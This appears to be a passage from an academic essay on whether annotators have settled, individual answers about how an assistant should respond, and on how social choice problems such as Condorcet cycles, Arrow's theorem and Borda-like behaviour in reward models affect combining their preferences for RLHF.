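Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truth describes VariErr better than a single shared truth, but their own criterion only partly supports this. They say that the item variance should be much larger than the other three if truth is shared, and that the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance if truth is individual. On these figures, the labeller variance is close to zero and the pair variance is about a quarter of the item variance, so VariErr does not meet the condition for individual truth. It does not meet the condition for shared truth either, because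 the judge variance is slightly larger than the item variance.

Their explanation of the formula is looser. In it, they take high variance among labellers *or* judges as a sign of individual truth, and the figure of 1.16 for judges meets that criterion. They also expect most tasks to be a mixture, and "mixture" describes this task better.

The judge variance is hard to interpret, though. It shows that some judges accepted more labels than others, but two judges could agree about which labels are most plausible and differ only in where they draw the line. With a vague term like "too scornful", the dispute is about where to draw the line, so a difference in leniency could be a difference in standards. But in VariErr, the judges assessed labels together with their explanations, so the lenient judges may just have been more patient with a colleague's reasoning.

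The small pair variance is also only weak evidence against individual truth. The framework defines a personal truth as one person's deviation on one item, but the acceptance model has no term for a particular judge's view of a particular item. If Ben had an unusual, stable answer about the poem and another about a eulogy, without regularly siding with anyone, none of the four variances would reflect those answers.

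Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much people vary, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the components can be hard to separate with so few people. Many of the labels that annotators accepted presumably matched their own, so the 90% acceptance rate may not show that they are flexible. A better test of whether each person has exactly one answer would be how often they accepted a label that differed from their own.

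### Other causes of the same pattern

Even if the pair variance were large, there could still be one right answer. Chew and colleagues point out that two annotators might keep accepting each other's labels because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying on word overlap, or because they learned from the same guidelines or examples. Specialists might also side with specialists and novices with novices, so that what looks like a difference in perspective is a difference in knowledge. Chew and colleagues therefore call their method evidence toward genuine variation between people, "not a proof of" it.

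The divided group could have the same problem. Imagine that its 50 decliners all wrongly believe that the poem would be illegal where the user lives, and would otherwise accept it. They tick only "decline" when asked for every acceptable answer. They give the same answer a month later, stand by it on review and side with one another on similar requests. On all of these tests they would look like people with a different standard, but they have the same standard as the other 50 and are wrong about the law. To discover this, the developer would have to ask for their reasons, or correct them about the law and ask again.

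## Whether each person has a settled answer

The satirical poem example assumes that the annotators give the same answers a month later, but real annotators may not. If Amira wants the assistant to write the poem when asked on Monday, but wants it to decline when asked on Friday, having learned nothing in between, then "the response Amira intends" fails to identify a response, just as "the intended response" did. The annotator-relative view requires people to have definite answers, and researchers who study surveys and decisions have doubted for decades that they usually do.

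### Opinions made up on the spot

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. The correlation was low on several political issues, according to *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. Researchers call such answers **non-attitudes**. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. An annotator who has never thought about religious satire can tick "decline" in a second, and nothing in the recorded answer distinguishes her tick from Ben's.

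The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking of their options. They build a preference while answering, using whatever seems relevant at the time. This is called a **constructed preference**. People sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. They also react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which are the same thing. One explanation is that people hold a mixture of considerations and answer based on whichever come to mind. Amira might think of free expression if she had just read about a jailed cartoonist, and of believers' feelings if she had just read about an attack on a congregation.

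Constructed preferences still carry some information. If Amira picks the poem in 75% of contexts, she tends to prefer it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training a system on that tendency can be defensible. But two of her answers, given in contexts chosen at random, would conflict 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25).

Neither Converse nor Slovic studied people who label data for AI systems. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that comparing two concrete replies is sometimes easier than answering an abstract policy question, and that annotators probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. But contested requests are more like the survey questions, because they involve values and often a situation the annotator hasn't considered before.

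### How often annotators agree with themselves

Developers could check whether each annotator has a settled answer by asking the same question again, but few do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that annotation teams commonly reduce quality to agreement between different people. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Many of the others had no reason to report it, but 56 is still very few, and over half of those were about machine translation. Most of the researchers who gave enough detail had repeated the items within a single session, when annotators might remember their earlier answers.

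Abercrombie and colleagues then ran a test with a longer gap of two weeks. They chose 50 items from each of four datasets, all ones on which the original annotators had disagreed a lot, and had 16 crowdworkers label every item twice.

| Task | Agreement with another person | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Is this post offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is this text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
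| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

If the annotators were like the divided group, they would agree with themselves every time and with one another about half the time. Here the two figures are only 7.5 points apart, so an annotator's label from two weeks earlier predicted her present label only slightly better than another annotator's label did. A few careless workers can't explain this, because even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of her labels.

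Everyone may have had a settled answer and sometimes chosen the wrong label by mistake. On the offensive-language task, which had two labels, a slip rate of 15% would produce the observed self-agreement. But then the 68.3% agreement between people would imply that two annotators had the same underlying answer about seven times in eight, even though the researchers had picked the items for disagreement. Alternatively, about half of the judgements might have been settled and the rest coin tosses. Both explanations weaken the relative view, because the first implies that people rarely have different answers and the second that they often have no answer.

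The study is small, with 16 people and 50 items per task, and none of the tasks was about what an assistant should do. Abercrombie and colleagues had also hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to distinguish differences of perspective (people disagree with others but not with themselves) from ambiguity (they disagree with both). But when two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their classifications had no significant relationship with the agreement figures, and on some tasks the experts hardly agreed with each other.

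*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) provides some evidence on the other side. Annotators judging whether one sentence follows from another could choose several labels, and in 83% of responses they chose only one. This suggests that most of them had a clear judgement and that much of the variation lay between people. But a person can be sure of one answer today and equally sure of a different one next month. The 83% figure reflects how many labels people accept on one occasion, whereas Abercrombie and colleagues measured whether people give the same label again later.

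An answer can also be partly settled. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months, and put the boundaries in much the same places (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) but often changed the labels (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity with them doesn't explain the changes. A result from one person may not be typical, but an annotator might similarly notice the same mocking lines in a poem every time and be unable to decide from one month to the next whether they are too scornful.

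### Unstable ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unsettled answers in two datasets of judgements about AI. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. By this measure, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

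Most pairs were therefore consistent, and differences between the replies may explain many of the inconsistent ones. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies, and a person can reasonably give different replies different scores. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It is 54.9% for a much wider pool at the same similarity threshold, according to an appendix.

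Li and colleagues did not intend the PluriHarms prompts to be interchangeable. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of their seven PluriHarms pairs differed in harmfulness. Those four pairs accounted for 392 of the 673 comparisons and, by the paper's figures, more than half of the shifts.

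#### The 44 exact repeats

To rule out differences in content, the researchers narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model twice, and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They then sorted these pairs by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Diagnosis | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
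| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unformed preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85 |

The percentages describe only ratings that had already changed, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, or how often an exact repeat gets a different score. The researchers also based their diagnoses largely on the content of each exchange. If they couldn't think of any plausible preference about it, they tended to call the shift a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries in that category, along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the other 18.

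This matters for the poem because only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. The researchers classified three as constructed preferences and one as a real but unformed preference. So the 57% comes entirely from small talk and factual questions, where hardly anyone disputes what an assistant should do.

A person's score can also change when their answer doesn't. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have been quite sure that an assistant should greet people back, but had no idea what number to give. Someone who rates a request 65 for harm in March and 85 in April might want the assistant to decline it both times.

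#### The reworded prompts

The other three PluriHarms pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. Across 281 comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

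| What both prompts asked about | Average scores | Shifts of more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor result may partly reflect a real difference between the two versions. On average, people rated one about 15 points more harmful, so perhaps its wording did suggest a more dangerous act. The app result is harder to explain this way, because the two versions had almost the same average, yet more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, some up and some down. The app was also the most contested of the three topics, judging by its average near the middle of the scale, though three pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

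On the four pairs that did differ in harm, annotators rated the less harmful version as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues say these reversals are probably non-attitudes, but acknowledge that they could come from unusual values or confusion about the scale.

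Bored or hurried annotators would produce some of the same results. The researchers answer that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies varied with the wording and type of content. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistencies, though people can pass a check and then lose concentration.

#### Removing the inconsistent annotators

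Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that person's scores. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others, so removing the others makes the remaining group stricter.

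But someone who gives 90 to every prompt about children and 20 to every prompt about finance will look consistent on this measure. Someone who gives 10 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a predator's will look inconsistent, though he may be applying a definite standard. A developer who filters annotators by this measure could remove those who pay attention to detail and get a stricter assistant.

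The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators at a time. In it, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) flipped when only the more consistent half of the annotators took part, and another 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from.

Some evidence from PluriHarms suggests that people do have stable views. On average, annotators' scores varied less within a theme than chance would predict. Li and colleagues found that models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to the individual annotator, which wouldn't have happened if the ratings were random. But the models might have improved just by learning that some people are stricter than others, and a person can be reliably strict without having a settled answer about the poem.

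### Three ways to lack a single answer

An annotator may change her label because she has no view, because her view shifts with the framing, or because she has thought carefully and concluded that neither response is better, and these cases call for different remedies.

| Source | What happens when she is asked again | What might produce one answer |
|---|---|---|
| No view | Her label varies at random or follows a habit | Thinking about the question for the first time |
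| A view that shifts with framing | Her label changes with the wording or context, and may hold steady if they stay the same | Seeing the request in both framings |
| A considered view that neither is better | She may pick either response, and can explain why both are defensible | A decision, because more facts wouldn't help |

To illustrate the third case, suppose an eleventh annotator, Hana, cares about both artistic freedom and respect for believers. She knows exactly what the poem would say and who would read it, and she still doesn't think writing it is better than declining, or the reverse. The two options aren't exactly equal for her either. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better option, but a slightly wittier last line wouldn't decide the matter for her.

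Some philosophers would say the two responses are incomparable because freedom and respect are **incommensurable**, meaning that no common scale measures both. Ruth Chang thinks people can often compare options without a common scale. Dobbe and colleagues explain her view with the example of someone choosing between a banana and a donut, who can't measure nutrition and taste in the same units but can still choose sensibly if the goal is to lose weight. Hana can likewise compare poems with refusals, since she thinks a refusal is clearly better than a poem made up of slurs.

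Chang proposes that two options can be **on a par**, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. Such options are "in the same neighborhood of value" but good in very different ways, and the choice between them may matter a great deal. She thinks a person who faces such a choice can create a new reason by committing to a feature of one option. If Hana decides to be someone who stands up for artists, she gains a new reason to favour the poem.

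On this account, Hana has a settled view before she commits, but it contains no single answer. She creates one by committing. However, ticking a box for a small payment probably does not count as the kind of commitment Chang has in mind, and Hana more likely picks an answer without committing to it.

Parity is therefore a problem for the relative view, and better data collection can't solve it. A developer can exclude people with no opinion and rewrite misleading questions, but neither step helps with Hana, who is careful, informed and not confused about anything.

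Developers could at least find out which of the three they are dealing with by repeating questions, rewording some to identify people whose view depends on the framing, and adding a box for "I have considered this and neither is better". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. At 50 cents a label, a 5% repeat would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency alone doesn't prove a genuine preference on the intended question, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test.

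### Armstrong's claim that values are underdefined

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that unstable answers reveal something about people's values, not just about surveys. His main example, in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, is a 1950 survey of Americans. When asked first whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% said yes, and 66% then said yes for American journalists in the Soviet Union. With the order reversed, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones.

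If the two groups of respondents were alike, at least 37% of people would have given a different answer about the communist journalists if the questions had come in the other order. Armstrong thinks most of them were mildly attached to both press freedom and their country, and the first question determined which of these they thought about. He thinks it is the wrong question to ask what their "true" values were, because their values were underdetermined, meaning that nothing about those values favoured one answer over the other.

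Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, distinguishes underdefined values from contradictory ones. A person's values are underdefined when she has no strong opinion and her answer depends on how the question is phrased. They are contradictory when she has firm opinions that conflict, such as loving food and wanting to be thin. He sees no sharp line between the two, because weak conflicting values become contradictory as they get stronger.

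An AI system meant to serve somebody with underdefined values has to fill the gaps somehow. Several ways of doing so will be safe, and Armstrong concludes that choosing among them is "not value-free". He asks whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values, and answers with another question, "do you want it to?" A person will probably be sober when she decides to count her drunken wishes, so her sober values determine how much weight those wishes get.

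The survey doesn't establish all of this. People might have definite values but give varying answers because they find it hard to work out what those values imply. A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post makes a related objection. He says his preference between A and B would become much more certain and harder to manipulate if he could live for a while with each choice in turn. The messiness would then arise because people can't predict the consequences of their choices.

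This explains some unsettled answers well. Amira may waver because she doesn't know whether the poem would amuse people or start a fight, and seeing both outcomes would help. The explanation works less well for Hana, who could foresee both outcomes perfectly and still find them on a par. Experience can also change what a person values rather than reveal what she already valued. The same reader says he used to value food more than his weight, until he got fat and had health problems. He may have discovered what he had always cared about or come to care about something new, and his later preference is the same either way.

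### Would reflection restore a definite answer?

A defender of the relative view can say that "the response Amira intends" was always shorthand for the response she would accept with enough time, the relevant facts and careful reflection. The index should then name those conditions as well as the person. The set of responses a person accepts, A(*i*,*x*), would become A(*i*,*x*,*r*), where *r* describes how the person reflects.

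Reflection does settle many answers. Non-attitudes may disappear once people stop to think. If Ben misread the request, almost any form of reflection would lead him to read it again and correct himself. When every sensible way of reflecting leads a person to the same response, naming the person is enough to define the intended behaviour, and it hardly matters which way of reflecting the developer has in mind.

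The difficulty arises when different ways of reflecting lead to different answers. Amira might favour the poem if she talks to novelists before believers, and oppose it if she meets them in the opposite order, even though she would have the same information either way. The respondents in the 1950 survey had also heard both questions by the end, but the order still affected their answers to the second one. Adding "with all the relevant information" to the index doesn't specify whose arguments Amira should hear or in what order, how long she should think, or whether her mood should count.

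Letting Amira choose how to reflect doesn't solve the problem, because her opinion about how to reflect may be even less settled than her opinion about the poem. Armstrong thinks this is true of most people, who have seldom considered such questions. To choose, Amira would need a way of reflecting on how to reflect, and she would then face the same problem in choosing that.

A stricter rule, modelled on supervaluationism, would accept an answer only if Amira reaches it by every reasonable route. This avoids imposing an answer that depends on the route, but there is no single answer when the routes lead to different ones, and somebody still has to decide which routes are reasonable. Even if every route led Hana to the same conclusion, it would be that neither response is better.

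Armstrong recommends focusing on the procedure by which people revise their opinions instead of the hypothetical endpoint. For example, a developer could define Amira's answer as whatever she says after a week, once she has heard the best case on each side, and could then find out what that answer is. She might answer differently if she went through the week again, and none of the studies above tested this kind of repeatability on requests to an assistant. In the VariErr dataset, annotators who reviewed their own labels two months later seldom rejected them, but accepting an old label shown with its explanation is easier than arriving at the same label again without seeing either.

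The defender can accept all this and still claim that intended behaviour is relative. If Amira's answer depends on how she reflects, it is relative to a person and a procedure. But the view began with the attractive idea that a developer only has to say whose intention counts and then find out what it is. For people like Amira, the developer also has to choose the procedure, and that choice can decide whether her answer is the poem or a refusal.

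## Whether individual answers combine into one answer for a group

Suppose a developer has stated how people should reflect, and each person has reached a settled answer about the poem. The developer may still want the assistant to follow a group, such as the developer's policy team or the assistant's users. The annotator-relative view allows this, because a principal can be a group as well as a person. But somebody then has to work out the group's answer from its members' answers.

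Social choice theorists study how a committee or an electorate can reach coherent collective preferences on the basis of its members' preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. They usually start from each member's ranking of the options, which contains more information than the one response a person accepts. Let W stand for writing the poem, M for the milder version and D for declining.

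### When every response loses a vote

Amira ranks the responses W-M-D, from best to worst, and Chloe ranks them M-D-W. Ben ranks them D-W-M because he thinks watered-down satire would offend believers without amusing anyone.

| Vote | Who prefers the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| W against M | Amira and Ben | W wins 2–1 |
| M against D | Amira and Chloe | M wins 2–1 |
| D against W | Ben and Chloe | D wins 2–1 |

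Majority votes between pairs of responses can form a Condorcet cycle, in which every response loses to another. This can happen even when each annotator has a definite and consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

The policy team in the earlier example had no answer because nobody had said how to resolve a split. These three people have a rule, majority vote, but it doesn't give them an answer either. If the group's intended response is the one that a majority prefers to each alternative, the group has no intended response, although each member has one.

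They could vote on two responses first and then put the winner against the third, but the order would decide the result. If they start with W against M, D wins in the end. If they start with M against D, W wins, and if they start with D against W, M wins.

However, the cycle depends on Ben's unusual ranking. Suppose everyone placed the responses on a scale from refusal to full satire and preferred those closer to their favourite point. Ben would then rank M above W, and M would beat both others. With an odd number of voters, rankings of this kind never produce a cycle. People probably rank replies this way in many disputes about how harsh a reply may be, so cycles may be less common than the example suggests. Cycles arise more easily when people care about several things at once, such as accuracy, length and offence.

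### Nine people and three winners

A group can also have more than one answer. Suppose four of nine people rank the responses W-M-D from best to worst, three rank them D-M-W and two rank them M-D-W.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first choices | W 4, D 3, M 2 | W |
| Runoff between the top two | D 5, W 4 | D |
| Pairwise majority | M beats W 5–4 and D 6–3 | M |
| Borda count: 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second | M 11, W 8, D 8 | M |

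The rankings are the same throughout, so the difference comes entirely from the rule. Each rule has some merit. W has the most supporters, though five people rank it last. D wins the final vote, and nobody ranks M last.

The case for M, the milder version, depends on counting second choices. If each person accepts exactly one response, as annotator-relative determinacy requires, seven of the nine think the assistant shouldn't give M. They would only mind it less than the response they put last. A developer who calls M the group's intended response is therefore reporting what these people would object to least instead of what they accept.

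### Arrow's theorem

It would help if one rule were clearly the right one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed some conditions that a good rule might meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
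- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails the second because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the fifth. In the group of nine, M beats W by 11 points to 8. If the four who favour the poem moved D from last place to second, M would fall to 7 points and rank below W, although nobody had changed how they ranked M against W.

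The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that the idea of government by "the will of the people" is incoherent. His conclusion goes further than the proof, which concerns rules that must handle every possible set of rankings. A particular group may have a clear majority ranking, as the nine do (M, then D, then W). Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and a developer could reasonably give one of them up. The theorem does mean that a few modest requirements can't identify a single best rule for working out what any group intends.

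Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options, and majority vote then works well. A form that offers only "comply" and "decline" therefore avoids the problem, but its designer has already removed the milder version, which would have beaten both.

Another way to avoid the problem is to collect grades or strengths of preference instead of rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Even if it does make sense, the instability of people's numerical ratings would still be a problem.

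### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers who train a model on many people's preferences already use a voting rule, whether or not they chose one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies that rule. It uses the term **hidden context** for anything that affects annotators' feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity or the day of the week. The input therefore doesn't distinguish a conflict between Amira's answers on Monday and Friday from a conflict between Amira and Ben.

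A standard reward model gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*), and treats the chance that an annotator prefers *y* to *z* as

*σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score and predicts that a response scoring one point higher than another will win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. At that point, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by their actual average win rate, which is the same as ranking them by Borda count.

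For the group of nine, M wins 61% of its comparisons on average, and W and D each win 44%. The reward model will therefore favour M and score W and D equally, although five of the nine prefer D to W.

In the three-person cycle, every response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. They would also get the same score if everyone were indifferent and tossed coins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the idealised last stage of training, in which only differences in score change the odds of one response against another. With equal scores, those odds would stay where earlier training had put them. The assistant would still answer the request, but the three people's preferences would not have determined which response it gave.

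These results assume unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and, in Siththaranjan and colleagues' version, pairs chosen uniformly at random. Real training only approximates these conditions. A step that looks like routine data cleaning can also change the rule, and with it the group's answer. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. If three of five people rank the responses W-M-D and two rank them M-D-W, M wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, but W wins under Copeland because it beats both of the others.

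#### Near-copies and false votes

The result also depends on which candidates are listed. Suppose someone adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the poem, which all nine people rank just below the original. With four candidates, a first place is worth 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1. W now gets 17 points and M gets 16, so the poem wins because the paraphrase was added. This matters in practice because language models readily produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as close.

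Borda also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. The three who most want a refusal rank W third and the clumsy copy last. If they pretend to prefer the copy to W, W drops to 14 points and M wins, which they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have the same incentive, since their reports affect what the model learns.

#### Strong feelings in a minority

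In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback in which its customers compare answers. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants would help students by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of them would vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many it has.

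They propose training a reward model to output a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range indicates hidden context. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. For one version of the new model, the figure was 32.1% when the researchers used its average scores, but 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of each range, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. The ranges preserved the disagreement, but somebody still had to decide how to use them, and using the lowest scores gives the strongest objectors something close to a veto.

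### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

When every annotator prefers one response to another, Borda count at least ranks that response higher, but a trained reward model may not. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Ge and others that a linear reward model can rank the unanimously preferred response lower. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the problem can also occur with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks.

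In their construction, the voters agree about two nearly identical responses and disagree about every other pair. The model must fit all the comparisons with one limited set of parameters. Ranking the close pair correctly barely improves the overall fit, so the model may rank it backwards while fitting the disputed pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear models do follow unanimous preferences in an idealised setting where the training comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly, but even then the model can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

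These proofs show that such failures can occur, but not how often they occur in deployed reward models. Researchers have also designed repairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Ge and colleagues' adaptation of the Copeland rule, which respects both unanimity and consistent majority rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a method of fitting rewards that does the same and also ranks a response first if majorities prefer it to every other response. When majority preferences form a cycle, though, no consistent majority ranking exists, so the requirement to respect one is met automatically and doesn't help to choose a response.

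### How much a group can lose

Some researchers instead ask how well off people are on average with the trained model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that standard training fits a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's comparisons. They define a method's **distortion** as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average.

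They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that people choose more reliably when the difference between two responses is larger. A number *β* represents this reliability. If each person gives one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*⁻ᵝ)/(1 − *e*⁻ᵝ).

At *β* = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and the formula gives a minimum distortion of about 2.5. So even with careful annotators and unlimited data, for some populations the best policy would give two and a half times as much average utility as the trained one. When *β* is large, the worst-case distortion of standard training is at least about twice this minimum, and it can grow exponentially if the model must stay close to its starting point.

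An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. In the group of nine, it would always choose M. In the three-person cycle, it would give each response a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues like that such a mixture records the unresolved disagreement. It also treats the three people evenly, although none of the three intended the assistant to choose at random.

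*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows what a developer can gain by not combining everyone's preferences. Suppose half the users get utility 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half get the reverse. Any fixed policy then yields an average utility of 0.5, while giving each half its favourite yields 1. The paper also reports policies trained on simulated comparisons drawn from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 when the policy took account of group membership, and 1.28 under Nash learning for everyone together. This supports the relative view where people can receive different responses, as they can with coffee, but less so if Ben objects to the assistant writing the poem for anybody.

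Using distortion to compare methods also assumes that average utility is what matters. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone 2 units of utility with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who multiplies utilities instead of adding them will prefer the first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats maximising average utility, limiting harm and preventing strategic voting as different optimisation problems over the same set of possibilities. Even a developer who knew everyone's utilities exactly would have to choose which of these problems to solve.

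### Choosing the voters openly

A group's answer depends on who is in the group as well as on the rule for combining their answers. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), developers state which people should count and in what proportion. The system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. It repeatedly draws juries with the requested composition, averages the predicted labels within each jury and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse a decision. A developer could vary the jury by topic, with a larger share of religious jurors for comments about religion.

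Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging whether comments were toxic. The proportion of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the dataset's pool of annotators, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

Every dataset already has an implicit jury, the people who labelled it, so choosing the jury openly is an improvement. But the method doesn't show which jury is right, and 18 moderators may well design 18 different ones. The verdicts are also predictions of what the jurors would say, and averaging them is another voting rule. Averaging suits toxicity scores, but a developer would have to assign numbers to W, M and D before averaging them.

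Jury learning requires information about annotators' backgrounds, which many datasets don't record. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, instead group annotators by how often they agree, identifying them only by anonymous ID numbers. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin texts, for example, they sorted 11 annotators into three clusters. They give each text one label per cluster, usually by majority vote within the cluster, and train a model on all these labels. They tested the method on 40 datasets in 18 languages and report better classification than with majority voting across all annotators or a separate model for each annotator.

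The clusters are useful for prediction, but they may not correspond to distinct points of view. By default, the number of clusters equals the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one text, which depends on the budget and not on how many perspectives there are. Belay and colleagues also score the final predictions against majority-vote labels, so their results show that clustering helps a model predict the majority's answer, but not that a cluster has an answer of its own.

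### Can a procedure make an answer the group's own?

This may be too sceptical when a group has agreed on a procedure for deciding. When a parliament passes a law by a recognised procedure, we say that parliament intended it, even if every member would have written it differently. By the same reasoning, if the nine people are a policy team that agreed to settle disputes by runoff, knowing that other rules existed, the team's answer is to decline.

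This is partly right. A person can intend whatever a procedure produces, just as the bridge engineers could intend the bridge to carry whatever load the law requires. If all nine want the assistant to follow the runoff, they share an intention that applies to the poem, and the four who prefer W can sincerely say that the team decided against W.

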